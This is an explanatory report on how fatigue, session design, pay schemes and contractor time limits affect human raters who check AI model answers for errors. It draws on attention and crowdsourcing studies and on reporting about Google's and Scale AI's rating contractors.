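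A particular kind of error can be rare even when flawed answers are common. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, studied millions of searches from a game in which players screen luggage for 78 illegal items. Players spotted an item 92% of the time if it appeared in more than 1% of searches, but only 27% of the time if it appeared in fewer than 0.15%, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The rare items were different objects from the common ones, so some may have been harder to recognise. Still, raters who see wrong sums every day and an invented court case once a month could easily stop looking for invented cases.

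Comparing two answers may be less vulnerable to fatigue and inattention than approving or rejecting one, because the rater has to choose and can't just report that nothing is wrong. However, a rater who expects both answers to be correct may choose on style and miss an error that checking could have caught.

### What happens to raters over hours and weeks

Some of the best evidence on the effects of a full day's work comes from radiology. In *Long Radiology Workdays Reduce Detection and Accommodation Accuracy* (Krupinski, Berbaum and colleagues, 2010), 40 radiologists and trainees looked for fractures in 60 cases before and after a day of clinical reading. The area under the curve, the chance of ranking a fractured case as more suspicious than an intact one, fell modestly from 0.885 to 0.852.

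Most annotation studies cover periods longer or shorter than a single session, and few measure accuracy. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three students labelled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, their native language. They did the main work in seven batches between March and May. Their agreement fell from a kappa of 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 in training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches, most clearly for two of the students. The researchers interpret this as labelling on autopilot.

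The run lengths are weak evidence by themselves. If tweets with the finished dataset's mix of labels were in random order, the average run would be about 1.6, so the late runs were only slightly longer than chance would produce. A batch with more neutral tweets would also have longer runs. The sharpest fall in agreement coincided with tests and assignment deadlines, so the students may have been more distracted by their courses than tired of labelling.

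Agreement was highest, at 0.98, on tweets that all three students labelled within a minute of each other, and lowest, at 0.65, on those they labelled more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues therefore suggest that all annotators finish each batch within about 48 hours. But the students completed the early batches close together, when they were also fresh, so freshness may explain some of the higher agreement. Without gold labels, we also can't tell whether the tweets with high agreement were labelled more accurately.

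Henley and Piorkowski (2024) write in the conclusion of *Supporting Annotators with Affordances for Efficiently Labeling Conversational Data* that annotators begin to show signs of fatigue after an hour. They give no data for this, so it is poor support for a one-hour cap. Their ten participants labelled chatbot conversations for two 25-minute blocks, and all ten completed more labels in the second block, probably because they had learned the task.

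The contrary evidence also has gaps. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students each compared 60 pairs of short stories over seven days. The median comparison took 5.2 minutes, so each student worked for roughly five hours in total. Their pace stayed steady, and four of the seven reported no fatigue. Of the other three, one thought fatigue would have changed their judgments and two said "maybe".

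A steady pace doesn't guarantee careful reading, because someone who skims every pair also keeps a steady pace. One student spent a median of 108 seconds on each pair of 450-word stories, though reading both takes nearly four minutes at average speed. The researchers kept this student's ratings because the student was an English major and professional reader whose pace never became erratic. The seven students agreed on only 53.8% of judgments, compared with 50% expected by chance, and there were no correct answers to score them against.

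In *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2017) analysed nine million annotations from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They found that the quality of workers' annotations stayed very stable over weeks and months. When the researchers varied the quality they required, workers who fell short tended to leave instead of improving.

These findings can all be true. Crowdworkers can stop for the day when they get tired, or leave a project they dislike, so those who remain for months are people the work suits. The story project chose its seven students from 70 applicants and let them spread the work over a week. The Setswana project depended on the same three students throughout, including during exams. Quality can also stay stable from month to month but decline between the first and fourth hour of each day. Contractors assigned to full-time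 rating have much less freedom to stop, so Hata and colleagues' result is least reassuring for them.

### Designing the session

None of the experiments behind these choices used people checking model answers for errors, so each is at best a promising idea to test.

| Choice | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Breaks | Tested in monotonous visual tasks, where they restored or preserved detection |
| Session cap | Plausible, but no study here identifies a safe length for reading |
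| Mixing tasks | Plausible, mainly because some complex tasks show little decline |
| Random order | Doesn't prevent fatigue, but spreads its effects across items |
| Seeding errors | Tested in visual search, with mixed results |
| Asking for the most suspicious part of every answer | A similar instruction worked well in visual search |

Breaks are the easiest measure to justify. Five paid minutes off after every 30 minutes of work take up 14% of the paid time. If raters would otherwise catch 50% of errors, breaks must raise the catch rate to about 58% for raters to catch as many errors per paid hour. This schedule is a reasonable one to try first for quick, repetitive verdicts. Raters who spend 14 minutes on each item could instead pause between items, since an interruption halfway through would make them reread. A cap on session length should be based on the project's own catch rates, and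 it will work only if raters can meet any daily quota within it.

The organiser could mix tasks by alternating short factual answers with longer documents, or by having raters switch between rating and writing prompts. The organiser should change tasks after a block of items instead of after every item, so that raters don't have to keep recalling different instructions.

Each rater should also see the items in a different random order. If everyone works through them in the same order, only tired raters see the last items, and a second opinion on them adds little. This conflicts with the advice to have everyone label the same items at the same time. That may well raise agreement, but it is better for finding errors if raters' attention lapses on different items.

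Seeding flawed answers can make flaws less rare, and an organiser may already be doing it to measure how many flaws raters miss. If 2 answers in 100 are naturally flawed, adding 9 seeded ones raises the flawed share to about 10%. Raising it to half would take 96 seeded answers, nearly doubling the work. Caruso and colleagues found that the shift in criterion grew steadily with the difference in how often targets appeared, so even the smaller addition might help somewhat. The organiser must remove the seeded answers before using the ratings for training.

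*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that people searching for letters missed fewer targets when known targets were added throughout the task and they received feedback after each response to them. The benefit for a given target depended on how often that target appeared, so adding outputs with wrong sums may do little to help raters catch invented citations. An organiser should add examples of every kind of error that matters, and give feedback on those examples without confirming every routine approval.

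*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, and only bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection, but they also raised false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases was no more sensitive than having two people screen each scan. An organiser who can't produce realistic seeded errors could spend the money on a second rater instead.

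Changing the question raters answer may be an inexpensive way to help them catch rare flaws. In *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy*, people picked out the item most similar to the target on every trial, whether or not the target was there. This greatly reduced the tendency to miss rare targets in three experiments with about 40 adults each. Raters could similarly be required to mark the most doubtful claim in every answer and check it before giving a verdict. They could then no longer approve an answer without looking for a weak point, though they would still need the knowledge to recognise one.

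### Finding fatigue in the logs

The most direct sign of fatigue is that raters catch a smaller share of seeded errors at the end of a session than at the start. If the errors appear in random positions, harder items at the end can't explain the drop. For an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 60% to 50%, the organiser needs about 390 seeded errors in the first hour and another 390 in the last, pooled across raters. The analysis should include raters who later quit and compare each rater's results with their own earlier ones. Otherwise, average quality can look stable because tired raters have left.

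Long runs of the same verdict can be a useful warning, but only compared with what chance would produce. If a rater gives each verdict with a fixed probability and the order is random, the expected average run is

1 / (1 − the sum of the squared probabilities).

A rater who approves 90% of answers would have an average run of 5.6 identical labels, and one who approves 95% would average 10.5. Abdulmumin and colleagues' suggested alert at 1.8 suits their mix of three labels, but it would flag every careful rater of a good model. A better alert compares a rater's runs with those expected from their own approval rate. This comparison won't catch someone who approves everything, so the organiser also needs the seeded errors.

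Speed is harder to interpret, because a rater who gets faster may just have learned the task. The Setswana students' median time per label fell from about 20 seconds in training to under 9 by the sixth batch, but the largest speed-up came before agreement dropped, and faster labels were no more likely to be disputed. Stronger warning signs are that a rater spends too little time on each item to have read it, or that the written reasons become shorter and start to repeat. The organiser can then send a sample of that rater's late approvals for re-review, along with some from early in the same session for comparison.

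## Choosing how raters are paid

Raters may skip checks because they are tired, or because the way they are paid makes skipping sensible. Four pay arrangements are common, and they are sometimes combined. Hourly pay compensates raters for their time. A piece rate is a fixed price per item. Performance-based pay rises with measured quality, for instance through a bonus for catching seeded errors. With pay on acceptance, raters earn nothing for an item unless a reviewer approves their work.

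| Payment | What a longer look does to the rater's earnings |
|---|---|
| Hourly pay | Nothing, unless the rater has a quota to meet |
| Piece rate | Lowers earnings per hour |
| Performance-based pay | Raises the chance of a bonus, if the organiser can measure the errors caught |
| Pay on acceptance | Helps only with faults that the reviewer would notice |

### The price of ten extra minutes

Suppose an item pays $3. A rater who spends 5 minutes on each item earns $36 an hour, and one who spends 15 minutes earns $12. Now suppose the organiser doesn't pay for rejected items, and reviewers reject 10% of the quick rater's work and 2% of the careful rater's. The quick rater still earns $32.40 an hour on average, and the careful one earns $11.76. Even if reviewers never rejected careful work, they would have to reject two-thirds of the quick work before the two raters earned the same.

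A rejection on Amazon Mechanical Turk can cost a worker more than the $3 fee, because it also lowers their approval rating, which many clients use to filter workers. In this example, careful checking pays only if each rejection costs the rater about $18 beyond the lost fee. That is possible for a rater who depends on a good rating, but unlikely for one who plans to leave next week.

A fall of 8 points is also a generous assumption. Suppose 20% of answers are flawed and the extra ten minutes raise the rater's catch rate from 40% to 80%. The rater then misses 8 fewer errors per 100 items. If a reviewer looks at one item in ten and notices 30% of the missed errors in those items, the extra checking prevents about one rejection per 400 items. That is worth 0.7 cents per item to the rater, who gives up $6 of other work to spend the extra ten minutes.

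Bonuses for catching seeded errors work much better with hourly pay than with a piece rate. Under a piece rate, the bonus has to make up for the same $6 in lost earnings. If one item in 20 contains a seeded error, doubling the catch rate from 40% to 80% adds only 0.02 catches per item, so the bonus would have to be $300 per error. Under hourly pay, the rater loses no earnings by checking, so a small bonus may be enough.

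### Three ways of paying for the same search

In *Volunteering vs. Work for Pay*, Mao, Kamar and colleagues compared ways of paying people for a task that resembles error detection. Workers on Mechanical Turk searched graphs of stars' brightness for the small dips that appear when a planet passes in front. They could miss a dip or mark one that wasn't there. The researchers added simulated dips to a quarter of the 1,000 graphs so they could count misses. They randomly assigned 356 workers to one of three payment methods, and used a pilot to set rates so that hourly earnings would be similar.

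| Payment | Earnings per hour | Seconds per graph | Share of dips found | Share of marks that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.08 a minute | $4.80 | 35 | 49.7% | 71.3% |
| $0.0331 a graph | $5.58 | 21 | 45.4% | 66.0% |
| $0.0197 a mark | $4.80 | 28 | 48.5% | 63.5% |

Workers on hourly pay spent over 60% longer on each graph than those on the piece rate. They found 9% more dips and were right more often when they marked one, but each graph cost 40% more, at about 4.6 cents instead of 3.3. Hourly pay removes the reason to hurry but doesn't reward careful checking, and some of the extra money paid for idle time. Hourly workers were inactive for 15% of their sessions, compared with 10% in the other two groups.

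### Paying people to find typos

In the experiment closest to checking model answers, Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, had 1,000 people on Mechanical Turk proofread an ordinary article of 500 to 700 words. They had inserted 20 common spelling mistakes, but the workers didn't know how many there were. Everyone accepted the job for 50 cents. The researchers then randomly promised some workers an extra $1 whatever they found, offered others $1 if they found 75% of the typos that other workers found, and didn't mention a bonus to the rest. They also told half of the workers that finding at least one typo would guarantee their 50 cents.

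Among workers without this guarantee, the conditional and unconditional dollar each increased the number of typos found by 1.3 on average compared with no bonus, raising the catch rate by 6.5 percentage points. The conditional bonus was cheaper because fewer than half of the workers earned it. Total pay averaged 97 cents a person, compared with $1.50 when everyone received the dollar, so each additional typo cost about 36 cents instead of 77.

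The guarantee made people less thorough. Without a bonus, workers who were sure of their 50 cents found 1.5 fewer typos than those who weren't. Ho and colleagues conclude that ordinary pay on Mechanical Turk already acts like performance-based pay, because workers suspect that a client will reject poor work. In their model, a worker chooses the quality q that maximises

p × P(paid | q) + b × P(bonus | q) − c(q),

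where p is the base pay, b is the bonus, c(q) is the effort that quality q takes, and the probabilities are the worker's own guesses. Raising p makes careful work more attractive only if the worker thinks it improves the chance of being paid.

This explanation is incomplete. The reported differences imply that, among workers with guaranteed pay, those who also received the unconditional dollar found about 1.5 more typos than those who didn't. Under the model, they had no reason to try harder if they believed both promises. They may have been grateful for the unexpected bonus, but Ho and colleagues tested for gratitude in a second task and found no sign of it. The words "one typo" in the guarantee may also have led people to aim lower. In a follow-up, workers offered a bonus for finding at least 5 typos found 1.9 fewer than workers who had to find 25% of what others found, although 25% of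 20 is also 5.

With a $1 bonus, requiring 25% or 75% of the typos produced similar gains of 1.1 and 1.2 typos, though the first was not quite significant. Requiring 100% produced no significant gain, perhaps because some people gave up. Bonus size mattered more than the threshold. A 5-cent bonus had little or no effect, and across bonuses of 5 cents, 50 cents and $1, an extra dollar was associated with 1.4 more typos found, with smaller gains at the upper end. The bonus rule didn't penalize marking correct words as errors, and the main results count only real typos, so they don't show whether false alarms changed.

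Bonuses improved results only on tasks where extra effort helps. They helped people find typos and spot differences between pictures, but had little effect on transcribing handwriting, where people were already 95.2% accurate, or heavily accented speech, where accuracy was only 75.4% but people seem to have been unable to do better. Typos are visible errors, but for a rater without the right background, a knowledge error is more like an accent they can't understand, and a bonus won't help them catch it.

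Ho and colleagues suggest running a pilot that pays a few workers a fixed amount, then plotting the time they spend against the quality of their work. Each additional minute of proofreading was associated with 0.42 more typos found, but time and quality were not significantly related in the two transcription tasks. Careful people may be both slower and better, so a pilot with randomly assigned time limits gives stronger evidence of whether extra time improves quality.

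Fear of rejection kept these workers alert, but it can also drive away good raters. Many workers in Mao and colleagues' study stopped because they weren't sure their work was good enough. Some worried about their approval rating and others about giving the client bad data. An organiser who rejects work without explaining the standard may therefore lose conscientious people first.

Paying raters for all their work and discarding what is bad is kinder but can be expensive. Hartmann paid 41 crowdworkers and kept the labels of only 18, which raised the cost per 100 usable labels from $40.98 to $93.33. Labels from local students cost $68.75 per 100. A short paid trial, after which only the better raters continue, avoids most of that waste and still pays everyone for the work they have done.

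### When higher pay buys only more ratings

According to Mao and colleagues, Mason and Watts found in 2009 that people paid more per task completed more tasks but did not do them better. Mason and Watts attributed this to anchoring: workers who were paid more also thought their work was worth more, so they felt no better paid than anyone else. In an experiment on labelling images of disasters, described by Nesta, higher pay reduced accuracy.

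Ho and colleagues suggest that workers in Mason and Watts's experiment had less reason to fear rejection because the instructions told them what counted as acceptable. Another difference is probably just as important for rating. Each of Ho and colleagues' workers could do the proofreading job only once, so they couldn't use time saved by hurrying to earn the fee again. Mason and Watts let people continue to further tasks, and when another task is waiting, a higher price per task means each minute of checking costs the worker more in lost pay.

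Higher fixed pay should therefore improve error detection when raters have a set number of items, don't know exactly what the reviewer will accept and can find more errors by looking longer. When the queue is long and raters know the standard, higher pay should mainly lead them to rate more items. Most large rating projects are closer to the second case. Mason and Watts got more effort by paying only for completed bundles of tasks, but raters can still hurry through a bundle.

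Changes in pay may matter more than its level. *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets* found that the size of a bonus by itself affected neither quality nor effort. But when people did two similar tasks in a row, quality and effort rose if the second bonus was larger and fell if it was smaller. Ho and colleagues point out that even the smallest bonus in that study, 4 cents on a base of 1 cent, may have been enough to get people's full effort. An organiser still has good reason not to start with a bonus too large to sustain.

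### Clear rules did more than a bonus

In Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2023), *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, 307 people judged whether 100 photographs of building entrances showed barrier-free access for wheelchair users. Some had precise rules, for example that a doorstep may be up to 2 cm high and a ramp needs a handrail. Others had less complete rules, or only the principle that a wheelchair user must be able to enter without help. Half could earn a £3 bonus on top of £4.50 base pay if at least 8 of 10 randomly chosen answers were right.

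People with precise rules were 85.6% accurate, compared with 76.8% for those with incomplete rules and 74.9% for those with only the principle. The bonus made much less difference. People who could earn it were 80.1% accurate, compared with 78.2% for the rest. Its effect on accuracy was significant only for people with precise rules, who reached 86.7% when they could earn it. The bonus also made people 27% slower.

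The comparison is biased in favour of the rules, because one of the researchers had labelled the photographs according to them. Someone who knew only the principle and accepted a ramp without a handrail was wrong under a rule they had never seen. This also helps to explain why money did so little for the other groups, since extra effort doesn't help people apply a rule they don't have.

The bonus was also fairly expensive. It cost roughly £2 a person, because someone who is right 80% of the time has a 68% chance of getting at least 8 out of 10. The organiser got about two more correct labels per 100 photographs, at around £1 per extra correct label. Better instructions only have to be paid for once, however many items raters judge.

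Feedback may also be a better use of money than bonuses. *The challenge of variable effort crowdsourcing and how visible gold can help* tested five ways to improve labelling, including bonuses after the task and higher pay for items that needed more work. Only "visible gold" helped, which uses questions with known answers to show workers how accurate they are as they work.

### Bonuses that reward the wrong thing

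Paying raters to agree with one another requires no gold labels, and it sometimes works. *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* reports that workers on Mechanical Turk did best when their pay depended on predicting other workers' answers. This approach makes sense when most people who look carefully will see the same thing.

Paying raters for agreement fails when most of them miss the error. Suppose a rater is certain that an answer is wrong but expects only 30% of the others to notice. With a $1 bonus for matching another randomly chosen rater, rejecting the answer earns 30 cents on average and approving it earns 70. A biologist in the group that accepted the cell-division error would have lost money by pointing it out. Raters can also do well without checking either answer, by guessing that others will prefer the longer or tidier one.

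Paying for each error reported encourages false alarms. When paid per mark instead of hourly, Mao and colleagues' workers made more marks per graph (1.9 versus 1.3) but found slightly fewer of the real dips. In the pilot, before the researchers cut the rate, workers paid per mark averaged nearly $11 an hour, and some earned over $30.

A penalty for false reports can correct this if someone checks the reports. If a confirmed error earns R and a false report costs F, reporting pays whenever the rater thinks the chance of a real error is above

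F / (R + F).

A rater who earns $2 for each confirmed error and loses $1 for each false alarm should report anything at least one-third likely to be an error. If the reward is $1 and the penalty is $3, that threshold rises to three-quarters. The organiser can set the amounts according to how harmful misses and false alarms are. Like other rewards, this scheme mainly changes raters' threshold for objecting, unless it also leads them to spend longer checking.

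Bonuses based on gold labels come closest to paying raters for catching flaws, but they need items with a definite right answer. Wen and colleagues could offer such a bonus because their questions had known answers. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* that most choices between two model answers have no clearly correct label, so gold questions should be ones that careful people almost always agree on. Gold questions should also look like ordinary items, so that raters can't recognize them and try harder only on those.

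Gold questions need near-certain answers, or many careful raters will fail them. Suppose a rater must give the expected answer to at least seven of eight gold questions. If careful raters give that answer 95% of the time, 94% of them pass, compared with under 4% of raters who choose at random. If the questions are close calls on which careful raters give the expected answer only 60% of the time, just 11% of them pass. A bonus tied to those questions would mostly penalize reasonable disagreement.

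Adding gold questions helps less than ordinary statistics would suggest, because raters can adjust their effort to the test. In Liu and colleagues' model, the loss from being unable to observe effort shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of monitored items. Going from 25 gold questions to 100 cuts this loss by a little more than half. *How Humans Help LLMs*, a companion paper by Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), proposes monitoring whether raters are consistent with themselves, which needs no gold labels. But a rater who always picks the longer answer is perfectly consistent, so a bonus for consistency would also need some items where the longer answer is worse.

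### Raters who hand the work to a language model

A rater paid $3 per item can earn $180 an hour by pasting each item into a language model and copying its verdict, if each item takes one minute. A rater on hourly pay gains free time by doing the same. If accuracy earns a bonus, a rater may make more money by using a model than by working honestly. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models on eight tasks that economists use to measure how hard people work for money, and found that models now solve most of them accurately at negligible cost.

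*Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* analysed the keystrokes of 928 people on Prolific between May and July 2025. About 9% submitted text that they had apparently not written themselves, despite measures to deter them. They scored up to 1.5 standard deviations higher than the others, so a performance bonus would have gone disproportionately to them.

The share of participants who use a language model varies widely between platforms. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey on Prolific and Mechanical Turk in July and August 2025, paying $1.25 on both and accepting only people with approval rates above 98%. They estimate that under 10% of participants used a language model on Prolific and over 80% on Mechanical Turk. Since the pay was the same, something else must explain the gap, such as who uses each platform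 or how strictly it polices them. On Prolific, doubling both the survey's length and its pay made little difference to the share.

These studies tested for model-written text, which leaves traces such as pasted paragraphs. A rater who reads a model's verdict in another window and clicks "approve" leaves far fewer traces, so the rate of AI use in ordinary rating could be higher or lower than these studies found. Better-vetted raters also use AI, and some OpenAI contractors lost their jobs for it.

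It is still unclear whether higher pay would reduce crowdworkers' use of language models. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from crowdworkers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed language-model use. Only two respondents suggested that people use models less when the incentives are right, such as fair pay or realistic time limits. Better pay could make honest work worthwhile, but it could also attract more people who intend to automate the work.

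*Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets*, a trial registered by Kuruvila, Naidu and Song (2026), should give better evidence. It randomly varies base pay, bonuses, penalties and technical barriers for about 3,000 people on Prolific, whose tasks include data labelling. The trial is due to end on December 31, 2026. In *Human Reliance on AI Recommendations Under Time Constraints and Varying Financial Incentives*, Chupak, Loeb and Makowsky (2026) plan to test whether people will pay more for AI help when wrong answers carry larger penalties. If so, strict accuracy rules could increase the use of models.

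Asking people not to use AI is easy and may help. Xu and Malkin asked this of 50 people on Prolific, and none appeared to use it, though a sample that small could easily include no AI users even if the true rate were 2%. Disabling copy and paste on Mechanical Turk, by contrast, lowered the quality of the answers.

An organiser who pays raters for catching seeded errors can also run the items through several current models first. A bonus is best tied to errors that the models miss but a specialist catches, because a rater can't earn it by copying a model's verdict. The organiser can also use these errors to check whether human raters add anything to a model's judgment. The organiser will have to repeat the test with each new generation of models and replace the errors those models can find.

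## How companies set time budgets in practice

A rater's pay and the time allowed for each task usually come out of the same budget. Developers such as Google and Meta buy much of their rating from contractors and online platforms, which recruit the raters, assign the tasks and run the timers. Raters, journalists and plaintiffs have described the timers in some detail, but the contracts are mostly private, so outsiders have to infer how companies set the limits.

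| Step | What outsiders know |
|---|---|
| Client and contractor agree a price and a volume | Mostly inferred, though raters report pressure to cut times in order to win work |
| A pilot run gives a typical time, which becomes the standard | Inferred from the term "average estimated time" and from raters' remarks |
| Raters see a timer or an expected time | Documented in internal instructions, a survey and many interviews |
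| Quotas, dashboards or pay rules enforce the time | Described by raters and alleged in court; companies dispute parts of it |

### From a budget to a number of minutes

If the client fixes the wage budget and the number of items, the time budget follows:

minutes per item = 60 × wage budget / (number of items × hourly wage).

At $20 an hour, 100,000 comparisons of 15 minutes each cost $500,000 in wages. Cutting the time to 10 minutes each saves about $167,000. Bianet reports that some specialists earn $150 an hour, and at that rate $500,000 buys only about 3,300 one-hour judgments. These figures exclude the contractor's margin, training and quality checks.

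The cut removes a third of the paid time but nearly half of the checking time, which falls from 10.8 minutes to 5.8 because two 500-word answers still take about 4.2 minutes to read. An organiser could spend the $167,000 saved on having specialists re-review about 4,400 of the comparisons, at 15 minutes each. That is a reasonable trade if knowledge errors do most of the harm. A contractor who makes the same cut to offer a lower price has no savings left for specialists.

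Prices per item give a rough idea of how much rater time clients are buying. Lambert estimates that a human comparison of two answers costs from about $1 to over $10. If the whole price went to wages at $20 an hour, $1 would buy 3 minutes and $10 would buy 30. At a specialist's $150 an hour, $10 would buy 4 minutes, which is barely enough to read both answers.

Who gains from a shorter limit depends on the contract. If the client pays per comparison and the contractor pays raters by the hour, each minute cut saves the contractor 33 cents per comparison, or about $33,000 over 100,000 comparisons. If the client pays by the hour, the client keeps the saving. Either way, the client receives the missed errors and may not discover them for months.

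One rater's account suggests that contractors compete on speed. The rater worked for Digitive, a staffing firm that supplies people to Google's contractor GlobalLogic, and recalled a manager of Google rating projects warning staff, "You better get your times down or you won't have a job", because they had not yet secured the project. The account appears in *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the advocacy group TechEquity and AWU-CWA, a union of workers at Google's parent company and its contractors. It is one person's memory of one meeting, but it is hard to see why a manager would say this if speed did not affect the contract.

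### Average estimated times

Many contractors give raters an average estimated time (AET), the number of minutes they expect a task to take. AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. About 110 respondents (69%) had to meet AETs, and more than half of them felt the times were often too short to do the task accurately. Over 60% skipped or escalated tasks for this reason at least occasionally, and 33% did so every week.

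The two organisations circulated the survey on social media and through workers' own networks, so people with complaints were probably more likely to answer, and a union has an interest in what they say. But the survey probably missed raters who had already lost their jobs for being slow. The respondents worked for 28 contractors, and their jobs included content moderation and writing as well as rating. Nobody timed their tasks or checked their accuracy. The survey shows that the complaint is common, but its percentages are poor estimates for the whole workforce.

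It also leaves open how contractors calculate an AET. The name suggests an average from a pilot or earlier work. One Digitive rater wondered whether they were "in the middle of the pack" or leading it, which suggests that raters believe the standard depends on their colleagues' speed.

A time limit based on average completion time can become too short even if the first average is accurate. Suppose five pilot items take 4, 6, 8, 12 and 30 minutes, an average of 12. Raters can finish all five if they have a total of 60 minutes to divide among them as needed. But if they may spend at most 12 minutes on any one item, they have to stop work on the longest after 12 minutes, and the average recorded time falls to 8.4. If the company then makes 8.4 minutes the new limit, the average falls to 7.0. The limit has dropped by 30% and the average recorded time by over 40%, even though raters work no faster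 than before.

No company has said publicly that it resets limits this way, but raters at Mercor, which supplies professionals to AI developers, describe conditions that would produce the same effect. 凤凰网's feature, a Chinese version of Josh Dzieza's report for The Verge, draws on interviews with more than 30 workers. One of them, a television writer it calls Chris, switched off the time-tracking software while reading instructions so that the work would look faster. After running over the limit, Chris switched it off again and finished the task unpaid. A limit based on those records would be too low.

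Almost everyone interviewed for that feature said that requirements grew as a project went on, while the time allowed and the pay shrank. Part of this may have a more innocent explanation, since raters get quicker with practice and a client may offer less for the next batch. An organiser can check by watching a few raters work through whole tasks, including reading the instructions, paying them for every minute, and comparing the time they take with the logs.

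How companies enforce time limits is better documented than how they calculate them. Managers on Chris's projects threatened to remove people who did not finish tasks quickly enough, and people who mentioned in the group chat that they had gone over time were sometimes gone the next day. A Digitive rater who checks facts for Google projects told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that each task had a five-minute limit, which supervisors monitored closely. Contractors also measure accuracy. A GlobalLogic worker said raters had to be 97% accurate, and a rater at Telus, another Google contractor, gets a weekly score on quality-control tasks. But every item is timed and only some are checked for quality, so a rater who has to choose between speed and accuracy will usually be safer sacrificing accuracy.

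### What Google's raters describe

The shortest reported limits come from the early months of Bard, Google's chatbot, later renamed Gemini. *Google’s Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors* (Alba, 2023) draws on interviews with six contract workers and cites internal documents with deadlines as short as three minutes for auditing an answer. Some of the workers earned as little as $14 an hour. They judged answers on subjects from medication doses to state laws without specific expertise in them. Search Engine Land's *Google search quality raters shift focus to chatbot response rating*, citing Insider, gives a range from 60 seconds to several minutes. One rater in that article said a 60-second task required three hours of research.

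In three minutes, a rater can read about 700 words once but has no time to check them. Under the written instructions, raters were to look for misleading content using their existing knowledge or a "quick web search", and did not need to do a rigorous fact check when judging helpfulness. In one worked example, an answer about Michael Jackson dated the film *Moonwalker* to 1983 instead of 1988. The guidelines described this mistake as minor in context.

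A rater who followed that example would approve an answer with a known error. An auditor with strict gold labels would count this as a miss, even though more time would not have changed the rater's decision. The same instructions also covered evidence for the right dose of lisinopril, a drug for high blood pressure, where relying on a quick search is much riskier. An organiser should check which errors raters were instructed to overlook before attributing missed errors to the time limit or the raters.

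Google told Alba that some workers who worried about accuracy may have been rating tone or presentation instead, that it has many other ways of improving accuracy, and that the ratings don't directly affect its models' output. Ed Stackhouse, who worked for the contractor Appen, had described an automated system that flagged raters for exceeding time targets, but Google denied this. It also said that its suppliers, as the employers, decide pay, hours and tasks. According to Tom's Hardware, Google later said much the same about GlobalLogic's responsibility for working conditions.

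Limits for Gemini were longer but also fell. The Guardian reported in September 2025 that raters' time limit per task had been cut from 30 minutes to 15, and some tasks allowed only about ten. Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*, which summarises that investigation, reports that GlobalLogic paid $16 to $21 an hour. At those wages, cutting 15 minutes would save $4 to $5.25 per task. One rater felt pressed to work faster while handling material on chemotherapy for bladder cancer. It is not publicly known whether Google or GlobalLogic chose the new limit, or whether anyone compared the quality of ratings before and after.

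Google again responded that raters help measure how well its systems work and do not directly affect its algorithms or models. If that is true, missed errors don't train Gemini to repeat them, but they would still make Gemini look more accurate than it is. If Google compares versions of a model by their average ratings, a version whose errors are harder to spot could also get the higher average and reach users.

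In December 2024 the rules on skipping prompts also changed for GlobalLogic's raters, according to Android Authority's *Google accused of lowering the bar for how reviewers rate Gemini output* (2024), which followed a TechCrunch report. Raters had previously been told to skip a prompt if they lacked critical expertise, for example in coding or mathematics. Now they were told not to skip prompts that need specialised knowledge, but to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and add a note that they lacked the background.

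Google defended the change by saying that raters also give useful feedback on style and format, and that the ratings matter only in aggregate. The point about style is fair, since someone who knows no chemistry can still see that an answer is rambling. The change does little harm if Google leaves out the ratings marked with a note when it measures accuracy. If it averages them with the rest, approvals from people who couldn't judge the content count as evidence that the content was right.

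A rater who can't skip an unfamiliar subject has to learn something about it, and a limit of ten or fifteen minutes leaves little time for that after reading the answers. Removing a skip option will probably increase the average time needed per item, because the hardest items stay in the queue.

### When the timer runs out

On some projects, raters who exceed the time limit earn less for the extra time or lose all pay for the task. The most detailed evidence concerns Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI. It comes from AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, which draws on over 50 interviews with contractors for Outlier and its competitors. Outlier's raters could abandon a task at the limit or continue at a reduced rate. Two raters on different continents said they were paid nothing if they also used up the extra time, though this did not apply to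 every project. One of them, a teacher with a doctorate, spent two hours reworking a document but ran out of time after fixing one of the two problems the system had flagged.

Some of Outlier's UK job advertisements support part of this account, warning that "lower rates may apply" to work such as onboarding and "project overtime phases". Outlier replied to AlgorithmWatch's questions about wage theft but did not answer them specifically. A former Outlier worker told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that tasks on certain projects expired after an hour, and that anyone still working on one was not paid for it.

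Steve McKinney, a former worker, made a similar claim in a lawsuit he filed against Scale AI in California in December 2024. According to Virginia Lawyers Weekly's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* (2025), the suit alleges that the company promised $25 to $40 an hour, but that its algorithms reduced or denied payment when work exceeded the time limit. The complaint also alleges that workers had too little time for safety work, such as drafting responses to questions about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Trainers Get Little Time to Create Safety Data, Suit Says* (2024). The plaintiffs' lawyers, Clarkson Law Firm, also sued another supplier, Surge AI, in May 2025 over issues including unpaid overtime and training.

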